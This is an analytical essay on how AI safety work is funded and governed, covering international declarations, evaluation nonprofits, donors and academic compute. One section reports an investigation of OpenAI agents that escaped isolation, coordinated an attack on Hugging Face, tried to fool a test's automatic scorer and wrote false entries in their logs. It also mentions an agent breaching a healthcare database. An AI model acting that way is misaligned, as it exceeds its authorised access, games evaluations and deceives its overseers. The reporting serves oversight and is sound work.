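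On 21 September 2026, the leaders of about 20 countries, among them Singapore, Canada and Australia, joined the European Union in calling for control of frontier AI. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that they asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed. The two governments agreed that same week on their own channel for reporting AI incidents. The declaration probably did not lead to the channel, because two rival powers are unlikely to have negotiated it in four days.

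The declaration is also far from a tipping point. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports 11 later endorsements, which bring the total to about 31 countries, while a third of the UN's 193 members would be 64. More importantly, the critical states have not endorsed it.

However, the United States and China may need information that others can provide, because a channel between their governments is of little use if neither knows what has gone wrong. Delo points out that no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that China divides supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill.

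Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary trial of AI incident reporting on 28 October, at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. He argued that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also see serious failures and near misses. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, participants would first agree on categories of incident and then find a secure way to exchange reports, as airlines and regulators do with near misses.

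Sharing incident reports is a good task for middle powers because they have many users and need nobody's permission to do it. The reports would not reveal everything, since users cannot see what happens inside a developer's own tests. The trial is still only a proposal. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says that expert talks will follow, with no timetable. Wong advised against starting with an elaborate new institution. However, CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that his foreign minister had raised the possibility of one at the United Nations a month earlier.

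Middle powers have also made requests directly to developers. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) describes a closed meeting in October at which several countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report incidents faster. They had reason to ask, because an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian healthcare database in June and the public learned of it in September, from Australia's prime minister. The meeting does not appear to have produced a public commitment to a reporting deadline.

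### The Seoul deadline

The best evidence that a text from a middle power changed developers' behavior comes from Seoul. In May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments there to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit the following February.

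Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, so the Seoul summit does not explain theirs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published their first in February 2025, as the summit's deadline arrived. The safety duties the EU was preparing for the most capable models could also explain this, but those duties began only in August 2025, so the Seoul deadline fits the timing much better.

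In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Anthropic acted as a norm entrepreneur among developers, and the South Korean and British governments gave its rivals a reason to imitate it and a date for doing so. South Korea shares the credit with Britain, which started the series and helped draft the text, and with the US government, which supported both at the time.

The companies did change their conduct, but only to a limited extent. Each chose its own thresholds, some signatories missed the deadline, and the text set no penalty for missing it. Publishing a framework takes a large developer very little effort. The promise to stop if the risks became too great was more demanding, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its own version of it.

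## Independent evaluation and alignment nonprofits

An organisation that works only on AI safety spends about 100 per cent of its resources on it, whatever it achieves, so the ratio used for companies and states is of little help. How much of the public good it produces per dollar is more informative. METR and Epoch AI have each published a way of measuring AI that governments or much larger companies now use.

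### Five small groups

The table's figures for METR and Redwood Research come from tax filing data reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Epoch AI (2026) published its own figures in an annual report. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Group | Legal form | Money | Staff | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit, formerly part of the Alignment Research Center | 2024: raised $13.6 million, spent $8.2 million | – | Time horizon; evaluations and investigations of frontier models |
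| Epoch AI | Independent nonprofit since early 2025 | 2025: raised $10.3 million, spent $5 million | 21 full-time | Capabilities index; data on computing; automation scale |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | 2024: raised $22,100, spent $2.9 million | – | Methods for controlling AI models that may be untrustworthy |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | – | – | Tests for models that hide their aims; software that monitors AI agents |
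| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | – | – | Research on how AI systems fail under attack |

METR, Epoch AI and Redwood together spent about $16 million in these years, less than a fifth of AISI's £66 million budget. These figures are already old, as Epoch AI listed a new grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The grant is more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025, although it may have to last several years.

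Income is a poor guide to the size of such groups. METR raised about 600 times as much as Redwood in 2024 but spent less than three times as much, because Redwood was drawing on its savings. Redwood still had about $6.5 million after debts, enough for two more years of spending at the same rate. According to Siviq, another site that reproduces tax filings, Redwood's spending also included a $250,000 grant to Constellation, a former Redwood programme that became a separate organisation. If Constellation spent the grant that year, adding its spending to Redwood's would count the money twice.

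Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a project's money and legal duties. Apollo Research (2026) explains that it became a company because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly. It now has a separate product team and sells software that monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour. This fits the joint-product model, since customers pay for protection and the public also benefits if fewer agents cause damage. But Apollo could also evaluate the models of a developer that buys its software, a conflict of interest that groups without products don't have.

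### METR's time horizon

Anyone can use a published method, so a small group can influence much larger organisations if it supplies something they lack. In measurement, they often lack neutrality, because a developer that designs its own tests has a reason to choose ones that make its models look good.

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is roughly 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

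A model with a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1 would complete about 89 per cent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 20 per cent of those that take eight hours. Its horizon would be only 30 minutes if the standard were 80 per cent success, so the two versions of the measure can give very different impressions.

Others have used both versions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an 80 per cent horizon of one hour and ten minutes for the most advanced model at the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI used the 80 per cent version and estimated that it was doubling about every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. This wording is misleading, because the 16 hours refer to how long the task would take a person,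 and the model might finish much sooner.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that METR's tasks, such as adjusting a small language model, leave out much of what researchers do, including coordinating five projects at once with a million lines of code and no clear test of success. If governments and developers all rely on these tasks, they may all misjudge how close AI is to replacing researchers.

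### Epoch AI's automation scale

Economists often study automation using O\*NET, an American database of what people do in about 1,000 jobs, but its task descriptions for computer scientists are too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI proposed a more detailed list. It divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how much current AI automates it.

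British taxpayers paid for an early part of the work that led to the scale. Britain's AISI paid Epoch AI to ask researchers what they expected AI to automate, according to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. The researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas (Owen 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). Chan and colleagues, including Joe Kwon, later drew on Owen's account of what AI research involves, and Kwon then helped write Epoch AI's list.

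Epoch AI published the scale on 17 June 2026. Exactly three months later, Anthropic announced an index that applies the same levels to its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, or helps while people do most of the work | Under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close direction | At least 64% |
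| 4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general request, under supervision | 26% |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

The share for level 3 is the "more than 90 per cent" that Anthropic reported for levels 3 and 4 together, minus the 26 per cent for level 4.

The share of the work that had reached level 4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent. Part of that increase could depend on how the raters separate level 3 from level 4, because so much of the work is at level 3. If they moved a tenth of the level 3 work up a level, the share at level 4 would be more than 32 per cent.

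Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic used its own models to rate its internal records. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI assess AI-generated work and that there is no standard method. Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures. The common scale makes that easier, but their results would be comparable only if they also used the same kinds of records and the same rating rules.

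Developers have adopted other work by Epoch AI. A Google DeepMind researcher said the company had developed a method with Epoch AI and used it to understand its internal models. The method combines scores from different tests and is the basis for Epoch AI's capabilities index. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic calculated the index for Mythos Preview.

### The investigation at OpenAI

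On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a list of questions to investigate when AI systems misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The next day, OpenAI agreed to an investigation. Six of the investigation's seven questions closely matched METR's list, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

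*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents findings from six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them from Redwood. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks in a test of hacking ability and were looking for ways to cheat.

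Wijk and colleagues concluded from their investigation that the agents' main goal was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had earlier said the goal was to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported.

More than 7 per cent of the agents' activity records contained deliberately false entries, which appeared to be small, easily spotted trials. In a summary for Redwood's blog, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model.

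OpenAI gave the investigators unusual access, but it also had considerable control over what they examined and published.

| What the investigators had | What they could not do |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | Recover the small parts missing from most records, or rule out undetected tampering |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs |
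| Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the records | Question the internal model behind most of the activity |
| Events between 26 June and 13 July | Examine earlier incidents in training or later break-ins within OpenAI's own systems |
| An agreed right to describe the scope and terms of their work | Publish other confidential information without OpenAI's consent |

More access made the findings more reliable. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 records for it. After the investigators complained of gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied another 1,196 records, some of which they already had. On the last visit, the investigators discovered that they had mistaken an agent's name for the name of a phase of its project.

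The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that people did not catch for some time. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, but it meant the outside investigators depended on a tool from the company they were checking.

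The investigation also left out three topics from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The last is probably the most useful to other developers, who could use the answer to avoid the same mistake.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. But readers cannot judge the redactions without seeing what was removed. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the American agency that investigates transport accidents,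 required by law if necessary.

### Output per dollar

Whether a group looks productive can depend on which output is measured. Epoch AI's spending rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and its annual report shows how several of its outputs changed. Dividing each change by the growth in spending gives a rough change in output per dollar.

| Output in 2025 | Total | Change in total | Change per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
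| Reports and papers | 14 | Down 30% | Down 59% |
| Notable mentions in media and reports | 107 | Doubled | Up 18% |
| Short data studies | 38 | 2.7 times as many | Up 59% |
| Website users | 987,000 | 4.3 times as many | Up 153% |

Epoch AI would seem to have become much less productive if judged by its number of papers, but much more productive if judged by its number of readers. Mentions are closer to citations, but Epoch AI decided which ones were notable, and a journalist may mention a figure without relying on it.

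Ranking by adoption would change the order again. The automation scale first appeared in a newsletter, so it would not appear in a count of papers, even though a frontier developer adopted it within three months. Adoption is the best of these measures for a public good because it shows that someone found the work worth using, but it does not show that anyone became safer. Anthropic's index may help people see how quickly AI research is changing, but they would still have to act on that information.

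Comparing groups by budget is also difficult because budgets omit much of what companies give for free. METR did not charge OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the six days. At its 2024 rate, METR's total spending over the same period would have been about $135,000. American tax filings generally leave out donated services, so such support may never appear in a nonprofit's accounts.

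To estimate roughly how much difference in-kind support can make, suppose the three investigators each cost $250,000 a year and worked for the four weeks between the agreement and publication. Suppose also that the nine OpenAI researchers each gave them two days, worth $3,000 a day.

| Resource | Value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' time | $58,000 | METR and Redwood |
| Model credits | $400,000 | OpenAI |
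| OpenAI researchers' time | $54,000 | OpenAI |
| Total | $512,000 | |

On these assumptions, the nonprofits supplied only 11 per cent of the resources, so their own spending understates the cost of the investigation by a factor of almost nine. OpenAI probably gave up less than the table implies, since running its own models costs it less than it charges customers. METR might also have used less computing if it had had to pay for it.

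A group that pays for access to models can look less efficient than one that gets it for free. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026. If Epoch AI spends it on models that METR can use for free, the same analysis will look more expensive when Epoch AI does it. The records of OpenAI's agents are even harder to value, because no group could have bought them without the company's consent.

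### What the groups gain

These groups need independence to do their work, and they also benefit from it themselves. METR's policy is not to take payment from companies for independent assessments. Epoch AI accepts paid work from developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donations do not subsidise its clients.

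Their reputation for independence gives these nonprofits more influence than most organisations of their size. In 2025 Epoch AI briefed members of the US Congress and advised AISI and the European Union's AI Office. One policy researcher called it "highly trusted by all camps" in a testimonial that Epoch AI chose to publish. This influence lets the groups spread their ideas, but it also benefits the public if it helps officials make better decisions.

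As at AISI, staff who could earn more elsewhere help fund the work by accepting lower pay. METR's 2024 filing lists individual pay for twelve officers and employees. Eleven of them were paid, and each received between about $150,000 and $275,000, including pay from related organisations. That is a high income by most standards, but well below what AI companies can offer. Because some researchers prefer independence to a higher salary, each dollar METR spends buys more skilled work than it would at a developer.

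Any risk these groups add also counts against their contribution. Epoch AI says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, and accepts that many of its projects may advance the technology. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, and developers can use such tests to improve their models. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that these would gain value if its work mattered most, but they give it a financial stake in the industry it describes.

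### Consent, staff and tests that wear out

These groups depend on AI companies' cooperation for most of their evidence about what happens inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that information on automated AI research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". As with AISI, this dependence gives even an honest evaluator a reason to be tactful about the companies.

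In September Apollo Research argued that outsiders need the same access as employees. It said the problems behind incidents like the Hugging Face attack began much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them. Apollo would gain business if companies agreed, but its argument fits the evidence that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack.

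Outside groups can do some work without AI companies' permission. Epoch AI tracks data centre construction using satellite images and permits, and Chan and colleagues recommend that outside groups use public sources to estimate companies' research staff and computing use. Outsiders can use such estimates to judge the size of a company's research effort, but not how its unreleased models behave.

The groups are also not fully independent of one another. Cotra works for METR and sits on Epoch AI's board, METR has paid Epoch AI to build a software test, and Greenblatt worked on the OpenAI investigation under a contract with METR. Sharing scarce experts is efficient, but agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

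Developers can easily outbid evaluation nonprofits for experts. METR paid about $4.1 million in salaries in 2024, and Anthropic took in about that much every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. One group sent only three people to investigate OpenAI, so losing one or two people could delay a project there for months. The public loses less than the group does, because published methods remain available and a former evaluator may improve a developer's safety work.

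Rapid progress also makes tests obsolete. By January 2026, AI models had together solved only 17 of the 48 private questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier. By September, Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to tell the best models apart, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had begun work on a replacement made of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check, so experts do not need to know the answers in advance.

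METR faces a more expensive version of this problem. Its result of 16 hours for Mythos Preview was near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Longer tasks cost more because people have to complete them first. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 50 tasks, the total would be $15,000 for one-hour tasks and $600,000 for 40-hour tasks. With horizons doubling every four months, the tasks would have to be eight times as long a year later and would cost $4.8 million, more than METR's entire payroll in 2024.

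## The philanthropic money behind small organisations

METR, Epoch AI and Redwood Research rely mostly on donations. A few donors supply most of the money, and several of them have owned shares in the companies that these groups study.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

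The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Its recommenders estimate how much good a little more money would do at each organisation, and the fund combines their estimates with Tallinn's own. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts that year's total at $34.92 million. It also lists groups that could use more than Tallinn was giving, in the hope that other donors would contribute.

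Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that most of the foundation's AI funding goes to other aims, including making AI more capable.

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns about 26 per cent of it, gave away $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two safety grants in that sum, totalling $1.95 million. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million, none of which the bulletin counts as AI safety. It now has an "AI resilience" programme, which covers model safety but also biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

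The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures and the bulletin's estimates for everyone else. Many of these estimates are guesses, and some money may appear twice because funders also give to each other.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
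| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

### Pledges and payments

A funder can announce money years before anyone spends it. The OpenAI Foundation's figures, which cover all its causes, get smaller at each stage from pledge to payment.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commitment of October 2025, with no time frame | $25 billion |
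| Spending that the foundation expected in the year from March 2026 | at least $1 billion |
| Grants approved in the eight months to early December 2026 | $1 billion |
| Money paid out in those eight months | several hundred million dollars |

The first figure comes from WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) and the last two from TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Some of the money has little to do with safety. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 community groups, including arts organisations and local news outlets, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

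Coefficient Giving's totals are also commitments. They include $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, so the $22.7 million grant that Epoch AI listed in October 2026 is probably the first year's share. Comparing the whole $68 million with Epoch AI's 2026 spending would overstate that year's gift threefold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's amounts are even less certain, because its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that some recommendations may never become grants.

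### Whose $10 million is it?

Suppose a nonprofit receives $10 million from one donor and spends all of it on safety research. The donor has a $10 billion fortune that earns 5 per cent a year.

| Who counts as the contributor | Resources | Share given |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit, by its budget | $10 million | 100% |
| The donor, by yearly return on the fortune | $500 million | 2% |
| The donor, by the fortune itself | $10 billion | 0.1% |

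The nonprofit gave up nothing, because it could not have kept the money or used it for private benefit, even though its contribution looks extremely large relative to its budget. The donor gave up $10 million but would hardly notice the loss. If the donor can deduct the gift from taxable income and saves $3 million in tax, other taxpayers bear that part of the cost.

Nonprofits' budgets therefore provide almost no evidence against the exploitation hypothesis. If the group consists of everyone who benefits from AI safety, a billionaire is one of its largest members. A billionaire who pays for a good that millions of others get for free is doing what Olson predicted. Researchers who accept lower pay to work at a nonprofit are a better example of small contributors, because they give up their own income.

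Among the donors, though, the one with the smaller fortune seems to give the larger share of it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies that Moskovitz was worth roughly $10 billion in early 2026. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for AI safety that year would be a tenth of this. The OpenAI Foundation held $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its expected $250 million for AI safety is about 0.15 per cent of that.

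The comparison is unfair to both in some ways. Coefficient Giving also distributes other people's money, and estimates of Moskovitz's wealth may leave out money he and Tuna have already given to a foundation. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely shares in one unlisted company, which are harder to turn into grants, and it had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. But even if the couple supplied only a third of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money, their share would be about twenty times the OpenAI Foundation's. Their long-standing interest in the subject probably explains the difference, so this is an exception of the kind Buchholz and Sandler's model allows.

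### When moving money changes nothing

Peter Warr's 1983 neutrality result concerns moving money between contributors. Because a grant also moves money from one person or organisation to another, the result raises doubt about whether grants increase total contributions. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it in 1986.

Suppose an actor has income w, others supply an amount G₋ of the good, and each dollar buys one unit. The actor contributes whatever it does not consume, so its consumption and the total supply of the good must sum to w + G₋. As long as it contributes something, only this sum limits its choice. If its income rises by $10 and the others supply $10 less, the sum stays the same, so the actor chooses the same consumption and the same total as before and contributes the extra $10.

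In a hypothetical example, a donor has an income of 90 and a group of researchers has 60. Both have the utility function x·G, where x is their own remaining consumption and G is the total amount of the public good, so each contributes until x equals G. The donor contributes 40 and the researchers contribute 10, for a total of 50. If the donor first transfers 10 to the researchers, they contribute 20, the donor cuts its contribution to 30, and the total is still 50.

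The result requires that everyone involved already contributes and that nobody loses more income than they were contributing. It also requires that the total is the sum of individual contributions, that a dollar buys the same amount of the good whoever spends it, and that people care only about the total and their own consumption. If any of these conditions fails, the total can change. For example, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that the total rises when money moves from people who give nothing to people who already give.

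Grants to expert groups often violate the condition that a dollar buys the same amount whoever spends it. If the researchers in the example produce two units per dollar and the donor produces one, the total rises from 70 to 73.3 when the donor gives them 10. The donor and the researchers also both have more left to consume, so the donor gains by giving the money away. A grant violates another condition when the donor enjoys public credit for it, because that credit is a private return.

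Earmarking a grant for a particular purpose can also increase the total, but only when the restriction changes what the recipient does. A group that planned to spend $2 million of its own on tests can accept $1 million earmarked for them and move $1 million of its own elsewhere, leaving spending on the tests unchanged. A $5 million grant would raise that spending even if the group moved all of its own money. Most research nonprofits have little money of their own to withdraw, so an earmarked grant resembles a purchase by the donor more than a transfer between two contributors. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Geoffrey Irving's new alignment group Resolution, pays for an organisation that might otherwise not exist on that scale.

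The neutrality result applies more naturally to several donors who fund the same groups. If Anthropic's employees start giving heavily, Coefficient Giving could cut its grants by the same amount. So far it has instead increased its spending, because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to have time to hire and plan before the money arrives. On this reasoning, its grants make later gifts more useful, which the simple model rules out.

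### Fortunes from the AI industry

Much of this philanthropy has ties to the companies that build AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Tallinn and the organisation now called Macroscopic took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Schmidt's fortune comes largely from Google, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. The grants do not necessarily come from AI profits, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were rich before Anthropic existed.

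Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make the link much stronger. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' promised gifts at $112 billion. The other estimates in the table come from UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which reports calculations by TechCrunch.

| Source | Estimated value | Terms |
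|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | $112 billion | 80% of their shares, at the offering price |
| Employees | $23 billion | Shares promised to charities of their choice |
| Company match | $53 billion | Three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff, one for newer staff |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | 5% of the company's shares, to spread the benefits of AI |

These are possible future gifts, and the founders' gifts may overlap with the employees'. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders can withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary. Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Some may then put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts where money set aside for charity can stay for years before a charity receives it.

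The values also depend on the share price. TechCrunch used a price of about $95, but within a week of the listing the shares had fallen below the offering price of $83. At $83 a share, the Public Benefit Fund would be worth about $71 billion, not $80 billion.

An employee who gives $1 million in shares under Anthropic's most generous match directs $4 million to charity. The other $3 million comes from Anthropic's shareholders, whose stakes shrink when the company issues the matching shares. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for matching, about 3 per cent of the company. Google and Amazon are among the shareholders, so they indirectly help pay for gifts that Anthropic's employees choose.

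Employees can gain from a pledge too. Mowshowitz explains that they receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These shares carry no right to profits and allow votes only on certain matters, but they give employees some say over the company.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund may not pay for political campaigns or lobbying. Charities for the poor and for animals also hope for some of the money. But if a tenth of the employees' gifts and the company match went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $760 million a year, more than all the funders in the bulletin gave in 2025.

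### Repayment or conflict of interest

These gifts could return some of the industry's profits to the people it endangers. Customers pay for Claude, Anthropic's shares rise in value, and part of that value pays for research that any developer can use. The money would come from those who gain most from AI, and individual employees would choose most of the recipients. A levy on AI companies would do something similar, but the companies could not opt out.

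However, the same money gives evaluators a reason to want the industry to do well. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of the founders' pledge by $11.2 billion, about twenty times what the funders in the bulletin gave to AI safety in 2025. One alarming report from a small group is unlikely to cause such a fall, but a group that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff may still hesitate to argue that the company should stop building more capable models.

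The strength of the conflict depends on who controls the money. A former employee who has sold all her shares has no further stake in the company. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, so a grant from either to an organisation that evaluates the related company would be close to a payment from that company. The same concern applies to academic research, since one of the OpenAI Foundation's two safety grants in 2024 went to the University of California, Berkeley.

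Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, KSL reports. They have not disclosed which nonprofit. If it funds AI safety, the field would still get more money when Anthropic's value rises, so the transfer removed the couple's personal conflict of interest but not the field's dependence on the company. There is no public evidence that any of these donors has influenced a finding.

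### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of the AI safety money in the bulletin's list for 2025, based on its own figure for its giving. Its $160 million grant to Resolution is slightly more than all the other listed funders combined gave that year. If the estimates for 2026 are right, its share will fall to about 56 per cent, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing. There are fewer independent sources of money than funders. For example, Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, started with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

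A dominant funder can influence a field without interfering in any single project. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to expand, spend more on computing and raise salaries. It has also cut the number of people who must approve a grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Such speed is valuable if dangerous AI is close, but fewer people now have a chance to notice a mistake.

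The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed how suddenly a funder can disappear. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and supports much AI safety work. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* describes the movement as nearly collapsing after his fraud conviction. He had also invested in Anthropic, so even then the concentration of money in a few people linked safety philanthropy to the AI industry.

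Spending by OpenAI's nonprofit fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit company. The nonprofit had mostly paid for OpenAI's own research, which moved to the company, so outside groups did not lose $48 million in grants. But the charity's declared mission gave the public no assurance about what it would spend.

Redwood's finances show how growth can make a group more dependent on grants. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, which works out to about twelve times its 2024 spending per year. If Redwood increased its spending to match and the grants then stopped, savings that could have covered two years at the 2024 rate would last about ten weeks.

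Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit for research on wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He sees a large role for midsize donors. AI safety groups have said more in public about independence from AI companies than from philanthropists. METR's and Epoch AI's rules on payments from companies do not, by themselves, cover a gift from an Anthropic employee. Such gifts could become much larger once most staff are free to give away their shares.

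## University safety research with little compute

Universities publish more papers on AI safety than the leading developers do, although a typical AI research project uses only a handful of processors and the developers have hundreds of thousands. Much of this research is cheap because it studies models that others have already paid to train.

### About four processors per project

Researchers train and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs). In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics. Where both the paper and its author gave a number, 46 per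 cent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, in some cases for experiments that the paper left out.

These figures show what researchers used, and someone who can get only four GPUs will choose questions that four GPUs can answer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academics' access to computing. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Newer chips are more powerful, so an academic with four of the latest could attempt more than either survey suggests.

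In *Resource Democratization*, an older survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents worried more about talent and data than about computing power. Labour may still cost more than computing in a typical project. The projects in Hao and colleagues' survey had a median of four contributors and lasted a median of 123 days. Over 123 days, four GPUs rented at $2.50 an hour and run continuously would cost about $30,000, while four people paid $60,000 a year would cost about $81,000.

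### Public machines and the developers' holdings

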